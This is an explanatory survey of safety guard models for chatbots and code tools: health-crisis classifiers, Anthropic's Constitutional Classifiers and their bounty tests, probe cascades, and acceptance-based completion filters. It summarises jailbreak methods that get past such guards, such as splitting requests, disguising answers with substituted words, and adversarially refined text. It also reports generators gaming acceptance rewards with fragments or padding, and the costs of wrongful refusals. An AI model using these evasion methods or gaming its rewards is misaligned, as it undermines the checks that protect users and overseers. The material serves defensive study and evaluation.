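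A guard that reads only users' messages can't detect a dangerous answer to a harmless question, and a guard that reads only answers can't detect one that is dangerous only because of what the user wrote. One example in Zhang and Ren's data combines a post by a suicidal 19-year-old with a request to learn Python. The model cheerfully starts a programming lesson, and its answer contains nothing that would alert an output filter.

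ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small classifier that checks whether chatbots' answers encourage suicide or give instructions for it. Mila, a Canadian AI institute, developed it with ROOST, which supports open-source safety tools. Its F1 was 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases. The developers have not yet shown that it works on real answers.

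### Included Health: clinicians read every clinical conversation

Included Health, an American virtual medical care company, tested an assistant based on GPT-4 with half of its patients between June and August 2025. A classifier sorted each query as standard, high-risk or emergency, so that riskier queries could go to staff. According to Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance*, doctors, nurses and a pharmacist reviewed every clinical interaction daily for seven weeks.

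The reviewers judged 96% of the assistant's responses clinically accurate and found that the classifier had sorted and routed 80% of queries appropriately.

The guard missed 1.7% of high-risk cases. Included Health does not give the number of high-risk cases, but there must have been at least 58, because one miss among fewer would round to more than 1.7%. If there was one miss in 58, the true miss rate could plausibly be several times higher. The company reports that in the missed cases the assistant still gave accurate guidance and directed the patient to appropriate care.

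Because the guard missed so few high-risk cases, most of the routing errors were probably of other kinds, such as standard queries that it treated as risky. The new classifier cut the number of standard-risk queries sent immediately to staff by 65%. Included Health does not give the original number, so the remaining burden on staff is unknown. Patients' ratings of their experience were similar to those in the comparison group (Included Health, 2026).

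The company trained the classifier on 200 earlier patient chats. It also says that clinicians' reviews helped it "improve the system over time", but does not say in its summary or press release whether it used the reviewers' findings as training data. It could equally have used them to change instructions, thresholds or procedures. The 65% reduction is therefore not evidence that training on reviewer flags works.

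### Few errors, few flags

Good chatbots make few mistakes, which leaves few bad answers to train a guard model on. Flo Health, which makes a women's health app, released a chatbot about sexual well-being to about 3% of eligible users and had clinicians review its answers. McGee, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women*, report that 47 of 5,195 reviewed interactions, or 0.90%, were clinically inaccurate. Only 13 were potentially unsafe, and the reviewers judged none likely to cause major harm.

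At that rate, collecting 500 inaccurate answers would take about 55,000 reviews, and collecting 500 unsafe ones would take about 200,000. If users disliked about 6% of the bad answers, as they did with BlenderBot 3, the 47 errors would produce only about three user flags. Users might flag even fewer medical errors, because many users would not recognise them.

Flo Health's team hoped to use a second language model, called the Critic, to choose which answers clinicians should read. The Critic checked answers against written medical and product rules. In tests on synthetic examples, it had a precision of 84% and a recall of 96%, both above the team's targets. In real use, it missed some of the inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers that clinicians found, so McGee and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on it to select answers for review. They do not report its error rates in real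 use.

Even the synthetic results suggest a high rate of false alarms. The design matched good and bad examples, which suggests that half of the test answers were bad. If so, a precision of 84% implies a false positive rate of about 18%. At that rate, the Critic would have flagged more than 900 of the 5,148 accurate interactions to catch about 45 of the 47 inaccurate ones.

Synthetic examples can make up for the shortage of real errors, as they did in MindGuard's training, but they mostly contain errors that someone thought to include. For this reason, McGee and colleagues had planned that, if the chatbot went into routine use, clinicians would keep reviewing a random sample of conversations as well as those that users or the Critic flagged.

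### When the generator changes

Replacing the generator can make a guard model less accurate, because the guard was trained on answers written in a particular style and the new generator may express the same mistakes differently. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) identifies this sensitivity to phrasing as a basic weakness of guard models.

It is hard to predict how often retrieved documents will change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) describes a test in which eight generators answered 6,795 harmful queries. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with the original query and once with retrieved documents added to the query, and the researchers counted how often the verdict changed. Answers from one Gemma model produced the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most for gpt-oss-20b. A company therefore has to test its guard with the generator it plans to use.

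Some classifiers take the generator's embeddings as input instead of the text. After the generator is updated, the same sentence can produce a different embedding. The classifier may then make mistakes while still giving confident scores, so a company that monitors only those scores might not notice. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining such classifiers every time the generator changes.

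A better generator can also lower a guard's precision. If the new model makes half as many errors and the guard's error rates stay the same, the guard blocks half as many bad answers but about as many good ones as before. The old flags come from the previous generator's errors, and the new model may take a long time to make enough errors to replace them.

Changes to the generator affect a guard that reads users' messages less than an output filter, because users' questions depend less directly on the generator. MindGuard, for example, improved the responses of all three chatbots in its simulated tests. Engineers can also reuse the labelled test messages for this kind of guard after an update, whereas testing an output filter again requires the new generator to answer the test questions and reviewers to label the new answers.

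Companies may not control when the model behind their chatbot, or the safety checks around it, will change. McGee and colleagues warn that the provider of a service the chatbot depends on can change either one. They would repeat their validation after such a change, and would also have to recheck the Critic whenever they changed the chatbot's rules.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong refusal

Farinhas and colleagues argue that refusing to continue a conversation in mental health support can itself cause harm, because it cuts people off from help and may make them ashamed or less willing to speak openly. By comparison, when a coding assistant wrongly refuses a request, the programmer loses some time. People who talk about trauma, depression or past suicide attempts are the most likely to trigger a false alarm, and they are also among those a mental health service most needs to keep talking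 to.

False alarms add up over a conversation. MindGuard's test conversations averaged about 17 user messages. At a false positive rate of 3.1% per message, the guard would interrupt about 41% of entirely safe conversations of that length at least once if its errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster in conversations about difficult subjects, but then the guard would interrupt the same patients repeatedly.

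False alarms also burden staff. When a member tells Dot, Included Health's assistant, about suicidal thoughts, a clinician phones them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Included Health rolls out AI assistant for members*. A false alarm therefore takes up a clinician's time and may also frighten the patient. Nelson and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alarms stop taking them seriously. This can harm a patient in real danger.

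A company can reduce the harm from false alarms by choosing a milder response, even if its guard doesn't become more accurate. When the guard in the mental health chatbot Ash confirms a risk, the chatbot shows a banner with crisis resources, and the conversation can continue. If a banner does a tenth as much harm as a refusal on a false alarm and protects people equally well, the company can lower the threshold from 0.05 in the earlier example to about 0.005, so the guard can catch more real cases.

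Ash also shows why the chatbot itself should be able to recognise a crisis. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations. A language model picked out 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm, of which the guard had detected 456. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 cases that the guard had missed. The chatbot had already provided crisis resources in 77 of these. Although the guard was trained on real usage data, it caught at most 85% of the real cases among the 800. Clinicians did not review the guard's 456 detections, so the audit did not measure false alarms.

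Some systems both raise false alarms and miss serious cases. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reports in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* that its researchers found ChatGPT Health's suicide alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but failed to appear in some serious ones. Moving the alert threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so the system has to get better at telling serious cases from mild ones.

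The company that sets the threshold may notice only some of the harm the threshold causes. A missed crisis can lead to a complaint, an investigation or a lawsuit, but someone who gets an unhelpful refusal may stop using the service without complaining. Companies can look for harm from unhelpful refusals by having clinicians review a random sample of refused conversations and by checking whether the people refused come back.

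## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: how an output filter holds up under attack

Guards for health chatbots lost accuracy because ordinary text differed from their training data. A guard against weapons misuse faces a harder problem, because the people it has to stop choose their words to get past it. Anthropic has published detailed tests of such a guard, called Constitutional Classifiers, which protects its language model, Claude. It is meant to cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

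Claude is trained to refuse requests for help with such weapons, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a novice gains little from a jailbreak that works on only one of them.

### Writing training data from rules

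Real requests of this kind are rare, and one detailed answer could do great harm, so Anthropic can't wait for users to flag failures. Sharma and colleagues instead start from a constitution, a written list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The harmful entries include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry.

A language model without the usual training to refuse wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removed any accidental refusals. The team then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For the first prototype, a model also read descriptions of known attacks and invented new ones. The team added ordinary questions and answers from contractors, and used no customer conversations for this purpose.

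The labels therefore come from models following Anthropic's rules, and "harmful" means the text belongs to a forbidden category. Including examples generated from the harmless list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without blocking too many ordinary questions.

Ordinary users' flags would be weaker training data here because they mostly mark mistakes, such as wrong facts, and include few answers that someone deliberately disguised. An attacker who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to give it a thumbs-down, and might give it a thumbs-up to mislead the guard. Sharma and colleagues did not train a guard on user flags for comparison, but their own classifiers generally became more robust as they added more kinds of disguise to the training data.

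### Scoring an unfinished answer

Claude streams its answers, so the output classifier has to assess each answer before it is complete. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful), training minimises

λ L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T.

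Here p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and L_BCE is the cross-entropy loss introduced earlier. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which discourages overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

At the start of training, p_t is the score at token t. Over the first three-quarters of training, the team gradually replaces it with the highest score up to that token. This matches deployment, where one high score is enough to end the answer. Using the highest score from the start of training can make training unstable, because only one token in each answer then affects the update.

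In the team's tests, scoring every token was somewhat less accurate than using a classifier that generates its label as a word, as Llama Guard does. The team still chose token scores for the output classifier because they made streaming simpler.

Some harmful text can still reach the user before the filter stops an answer. On 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7% when it checked each answer in full. Sharma and colleagues then cut each answer that only the output classifier had caught at the point where the stream would have stopped. A language model judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. During the first public test, a software error also let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

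### The first version under attack

In that test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took part actively and spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten weapons-related questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of technical details.

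None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues use this result in a rough model of how much the guard would hinder a novice. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the novice gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, the average chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. For a process with 50 steps, the chance of completing it falls by a factor of (0.95/0.77)^50, or about 36,000. The real benefit could be much smaller, because the model assumes that steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake by asking again.

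The prototype was far too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. To make a practical version, the team expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. This version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

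The practical version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be quite different.

People who work with chemicals would notice the filter more. It blocked 3.4% of harmless chemistry questions from public chat logs, on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. It also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test written for graduate-level scientists, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

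In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try for a week to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants put in about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

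### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further tests exposed. An attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them back together. They can also have the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. A classifier that reads only the answer may then fail to flag it.

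Disguises can also make the model's answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Since the loss varied, attackers may be able to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The original system had one classifier for the question and another for the answer alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and then checks the answer in that context as Claude writes it. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got Claude to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

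Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. That is less than half the rate, but at the old rate they would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A cheap check before a costly one

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the team put a cheaper classifier in front of it. Suppose the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first stage sends a fraction e of exchanges to the second. The average cost is then

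c₁ + e × c₂.

In the first version of this design, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and e was about 10%. The average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times c₂, and the first stage used 77% of it.

The final version makes the first stage almost free by using a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the generator's internal activations. These are numbers that Claude computes anyway as it processes each token. The probe's score at token t is

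σ(W · ψ_t + b),

where ψ_t is the list of activations, W and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a probability. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average cost is about 0.055 times c₂, an eighth of what it was with the earlier first stage.

Because the probe scores every token, one odd token could cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average its raw scores over 16 tokens during training. They also give the most weight to the points where the probe scores harm as most likely. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same harmless words. With equal weights, training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that shared opening. The unequal weights let the probe score the opening as harmless, but still heavily penalise a high score on a harmless exchange.

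When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe and the classifier make fairly different mistakes, and in tests on old jailbreak attempts, such a combination let fewer through than either one alone.

The second stage can clear the probe's false alarms, so the probe can have a low threshold without causing many refusals. But the second stage doesn't check the exchanges that the probe lets through, so the whole system's recall can't be higher than the probe's.

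*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little computation and rejected most candidates. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, the probe in Google DeepMind's version passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This version is more accurate than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

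The table compares Anthropic's four designs.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

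Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak. They found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer designs combined, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is better evidence of improvement than any single comparison, though the questions, prizes and guarded models changed between tests.

The paid testers may also have missed some weaknesses. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two exchange classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

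Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic and refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original. The 87% is the drop to a refusal rate of 0.05% from the 0.38% measured in 2025, on a small sample and with a different set of classifiers. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of these were correct. If one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get weapons information, at most 10 of the 500 refusals are correct, so precision is at most 2%. At 2%, the filter is worth using if one miss does more harm than 49 wrong refusals, which is easy to accept when the miss could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands of people.

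### Adding newly found failures

When someone finds a new jailbreak, engineers can add its topic to the constitution or its style of disguise to the rewriting step, then generate many examples and retrain the classifier. The same method can also reduce false alarms. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues did this by adding harmless categories that the previous classifier had tended to block.

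The new examples have to be good. Automated attacks produced some supposedly harmless texts that were too similar to forbidden content, so the team left all the data from these attacks out of the practical version.

An alternative is to retrain the generator on successful attacks, but in the team's early experiments the effects did not reliably carry over between settings, such as from text to code.

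Anthropic has since used a new classifier to respond to a jailbreak of its Fable 5 model that had led to US export controls. It restored access to the model in July 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure does not show how well the classifier handles other techniques.

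Claude also helps find failures that nobody has reported. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after responding. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, these assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A 1% false positive rate would be very high for blocking, but is more acceptable for choosing conversations to review.

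Retraining cannot address an attack that nobody has noticed. If someone finds a disguise that gets past the classifier and keeps it private, there is no labeled example to train on, and the self-assessment may miss it too.

A filter also protects only the traffic it checks, however good its training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left its biological weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

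### How general guards vary between fields

Anthropic can concentrate on a few kinds of weapon, while general guards have to cover many subjects, and their accuracy varies widely by subject. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples in eight domains. They collected rules from over 150 published policies and had language models with weak safety training write texts that broke those rules. They then edited each text slightly to create a harmless counterpart.

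The table shows the share of harmful examples that three of the guards missed, followed by the share of harmless examples they wrongly flagged.

| Guard | Finance | Law | Programming | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% / 1% | 36% / 3% | 50% / 33% | 14% / 29% |
| Granite Guardian, 3 billion parameters | 14% / 4% | 26% / 11% | 45% / 17% | 10% / 22% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 17% / 74% | 13% / 92% | 64% / 5% | 14% / 10% |

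The false alarm rates are estimates calculated from the published F1 and recall, assuming each domain had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

Llama Guard 2 missed the fewest harmful legal texts of the three guards, but only because it flagged nearly everything in that domain. On programming, it raised few false alarms but missed almost two-thirds of the harmful examples. An organisation therefore can't predict a guard's performance in one field from its error rates in another. The harmless examples were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary traffic.

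Some guards missed every harmful example in a subject. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the harmful finance examples, though it caught about 13% of those for social media and messaging platforms such as Instagram and X.

Kang and colleagues also took examples that all five of the strongest guards had caught and added text designed to mislead the guards. They refined this text using the guards' responses. WildGuard then missed 20% of the examples on average, and the five-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 93%. WildGuard's miss rate ranged from about 4% in finance to 36% for rules based on the European Union's data protection law.

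Of the 14 guards accurate enough to compare, 12 in programming and 13 in cybersecurity did better on conversations than on single messages. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that an answer is easier to judge alongside its question.

### Adding an output check after an input check

An output filter is worth adding only if it catches enough of what an input check misses. Sharma and colleagues measured this on a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude alone, 2% with an input classifier, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers.

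In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) found a much smaller benefit. Jev is a model that answers a developer's yes-or-no question with a probability. The researchers used it to guard a small Qwen model on 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. Jev blocked prompts it scored at 0.9 or above and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the Qwen model wrote an answer and Jev checked it without seeing the prompt.

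With this output check, the system answered 40 of the harmful prompts (5.6%), down from 47 (6.5%) without it. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.6% to 4.0%. One of the researchers read the 13 answers that the check had blocked and judged seven harmful.

The check hardly distinguished between harmful and safe prompts. Of the answers it screened, it blocked 7 of the 36 to harmful prompts and 6 of the 43 to safe ones. Some of the answers to harmful prompts may have been harmless, in which case Jev correctly passed them.

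Adjusting the input check worked about as well. With a single input threshold of 0.765 and no output check, the system also refused 4.0% of safe prompts but answered only 4.6% of harmful ones. Tuning the input and output thresholds together reduced the share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9%, but the researchers had tuned and tested on the same prompts. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the best setting did not use the output check.

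The two studies probably differ partly because of their prompts. The purpose was stated openly in most of the Jev study's harmful prompts, so the input check could catch nearly all of them. Anthropic's testers were trying to hide their purpose, and the purpose of an innocent-looking question may become clear only from the model's answer.

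## Code completion: the same user signal as a filter and as a reward

Few programmers have reason to attack a code completion tool, and a bad suggestion usually wastes only a few seconds of their attention. These tools predict what the programmer will write next and show it in the editor as grey text. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion, or rejects it by pressing Escape or continuing to type. Nearly every suggestion so gets a response, whereas users of BlenderBot 3 rated fewer than one reply in twenty. Some companies have used these responses to train a small model that hides unwanted suggestions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used them to train the model that generates the suggestions.

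### Copilot's early filter

GitHub Copilot was one of the first widely used tools of this kind. Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the extension that connects it to the editor and described how the extension works in *copilot internals* (2022). The extension contained a logistic regression model, which multiplies each input feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. The model used 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the probability was below 15%, the extension didn't request a suggestion from the generator.

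This filter ran before the generator, so it saved computation but couldn't judge the suggestion itself. It relied on signs that the programmer might want one. An opening round bracket before the cursor had a weight of 0.932, and a closing one had a weight of −0.999. All else equal, replacing the closing bracket with an opening one multiplies the odds by about 6.9, which raises a score of 10% to 43%. The extension skipped the filter when the programmer explicitly opened a panel of suggestions.

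The model had most likely learned to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, though Thakkar's reconstruction doesn't establish this. GitHub (2023) confirmed that Copilot used a small model of this kind and said it had reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%. A few months later, GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) credited a filter that used more of the programmer's context with a 6% relative increase in the acceptance rate.

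### Predicting rejection from Copilot's logs

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied how much better such a filter could be, using two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. The programmers had seen 168,807 suggestions for Python code and accepted about a fifth of them.

They began by working out when a suggestion saves time. Let V be the time needed to check it, E the time needed to edit it after accepting it, and W the time needed to write the code by hand. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion takes V + pE + (1 − p)W on average, and hiding it takes W. Showing it is quicker when

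p > V / (W − E).

If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, editing it 5 and writing the code by hand 20, the tool should show suggestions with at least a 20% chance of acceptance. This is the earlier threshold rule with time in seconds, and any time spent waiting for the suggestion adds to V. The team couldn't predict these times well. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they predicted acceptance alone and chose thresholds on held-out data.

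Their filter has two stages. The first model processes the code and the recent session, and if its confidence is high enough, it decides without running the generator. Otherwise, Copilot writes a suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the second model scored the accepted one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for a model without access to the suggestions.

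On past data, the filter could hide 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It also avoided generating 12.9% of all suggestions. The 94.7% precision should be compared with the 77.5% that hiding suggestions at random would achieve, since programmers in the test set had rejected that share of all the suggestions they saw. Per 1,000 suggestions, the filter would hide about 240 of the 775 unwanted ones (a recall of 31%) and 13 of the 225 wanted ones (a false positive rate of 6%). A stricter setting, without the limit on computation, would hide 52.9% of suggestions, including about a fifth of the ones programmers had accepted.

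Acceptance depends on the programmer as well as the code. In an earlier study, 21 programmers recorded what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or looking at documentation. Adding this information raised the accuracy of predictions of acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary logs don't contain it, which limits any filter trained on them. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, and recommend a keyboard shortcut for revealing hidden suggestions. GitHub put a minimal version of their method into Copilot.

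### When acceptance chooses the suggestion

The same prediction could serve as a reward. Copilot could write several candidates and show the one with the highest predicted chance of acceptance, or engineers could train the generator to raise that chance. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour fragments of code. If each line of a suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, a seven-line function is right only 48% of the time. A generator rewarded for acceptance would do better by offering one line at a time, even when it could write the whole function.

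To test this, they took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off after every token, and scored all the resulting fragments with a model trained to predict acceptance. Every fragment was a correct beginning of the solution, but the complete solution was the most useful. When the model's input included the problem description and at least the first line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. When the input included only the description, the scores did not favour short fragments in this way.

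The evidence is limited because the model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may themselves have been short, and nobody trained a generator on its scores. But GitHub later reported a similar problem in its own product. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company then also began to count accepted characters that stayed in the code. Early versions of its reinforcement learning then produced overlong completions padded with comments, so the team added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

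A filter trained on which suggestions users accept may also be biased against long ones, but it can only hide them, not make the generator write fragments.

### JetBrains' production tests

Mozannar and colleagues tested their filter only on past data. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes how JetBrains, which makes programming software, tested its filters on users. The company uses a trigger model to decide whether to request a completion from the generator, and a filter model to decide whether to show the result.

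The trigger and the filter both learn from anonymised usage logs. Accepted completions count as good, and ignored or explicitly rejected ones count as bad. The trigger has 120 features, such as typing speed, and the filter has a few hundred more about the context, the generator's run and the completion itself. The evaluation data cover four programming languages, with 61,000 to 178,000 generated completions and 4,200 to 12,500 users for each. Users saw only 31% of the completions, often because they had typed something else in the meantime, and accepted 31% of those they saw, so about nine in ten completions went unused.

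The deployed models use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and runs quickly. The team also tried a 100-million-parameter language model that took the code as well as the logs as input. At some settings it filtered out more completions while losing less of the useful code. They did not test it with customers, because it might be too slow on some computers and could memorise private code from its training data.

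The table shows the relative changes in the live tests. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Java filter | Python filter | Kotlin filter | Kotlin trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
| Accept rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Cancel rate | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
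| Share of code completed | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |

The accept rate is the share of displayed completions that users accepted. The cancel rate counts only explicit dismissals, such as pressing Escape or moving the cursor. The last measure is the share of all written characters that came from completions.

Hiding completions can raise the accept rate while giving users less help, because the rate counts only the completions shown. The fall in completed code could be due to chance in groups this small, but it appeared in all three languages and agreed with the tests on past data, so some loss is likely. If the accept rate started at 31% and completed code fell in proportion to the number of accepted completions, the filters hid between 35% and 42% of completions and removed about 7 to 12 unwanted ones for each wanted one. Filtering at that ratio is worthwhile if losing one useful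 completion is less harmful to the user than that many interruptions. Fixed rules, such as one that removes code that won't compile, ran alongside the filters and probably account for a little of the effect.

The trigger test shows why results on past data may not carry over to live use. The trigger stopped about 20% of requests, but generated completions per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that users changed how they worked with the tool, which created more opportunities for completions.

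Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report a larger gain from a filter that used only signals such as typing speed. The filter raised acceptance from 18.4% to 34.2% while stopping 35% of calls to the generator. If each call produces one suggestion, removing 35% of them can raise acceptance to 28.3% at most, even if users would have rejected every removed suggestion, so something else must have caused the rest of the gain. Changes in behaviour or in the group of users may also have contributed here.

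### The labels a filter removes

To collect training data for a new filter, JetBrains had to switch off the existing one. This made the product noticeably worse for the users affected, so the team gathered much less data for the filter than for the trigger.

The reason is that a running filter removes the labels for everything it hides, which is known as the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

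The remaining labels can be misleading. Suppose programmers would accept 50 of 1,000 suggestions that follow a closing bracket, or 5%. The old filter shows only the 100 most promising, and programmers accept 30 of them. A new filter trained on these logs may learn that suggestions after a closing bracket have a 30% chance of acceptance and show far too many. If the 900 hidden suggestions were labelled as rejected, the new filter would instead learn to hide the 20 good ones among them, repeating the old filter's mistakes without giving users a chance to correct them.

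### Random exposure

Showing a small random share of what the filter would have hidden is a less disruptive remedy than switching it off. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes this kind of deliberate randomness at Stripe, a payment company whose models block suspected fraud. The randomness lets engineers measure the current model correctly and gives them unbiased data for the next one.

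The system records the probability q of showing each suggestion, and the analysis uses inverse propensity weighting, which gives each shown suggestion a weight of 1/q. If the filter shows 1% of the suggestions it would otherwise hide, each one shown counts as 100. This method works only if every suggestion has some chance of being shown, and *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that the results become noisy when that chance is small.

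Suppose a filter hides 100,000 suggestions, of which programmers would have accepted 5,000. Showing a random 1% of the hidden suggestions produces about 50 acceptances, and the estimate is usually within about 1,400 of the true 5,000. Showing 0.1% annoys fewer people but produces only about five acceptances, and the estimate can easily be off by 4,000.

### Auditing what a model passes

Reviewers' labels can also be missing for text that a guard lets through. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's PinSieve system, which checks the quality of content on the platform rather than a generator's answers. The system scores items that simpler models couldn't classify, passes those with low scores, and sends the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers therefore label most of the suspicious items but see few of those the system passes.

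To find its misses, Pinterest has reviewers audit a sample of the passed items, and it records each item's chance of selection. The estimated share of bad items that PinSieve misses is

Σ 1/q over bad items found among those passed ÷ Σ 1/q over all bad items found.

Suppose reviewers check every item sent to them and find 800 bad ones. They also audit 2% of the 8,000 items the model passed and find four bad ones. Each of those four represents 50 items, so the model missed about 200 of 1,000 bad items, or 20%. Without this weighting, the miss rate would appear to be 4 in 804, or 0.5%.

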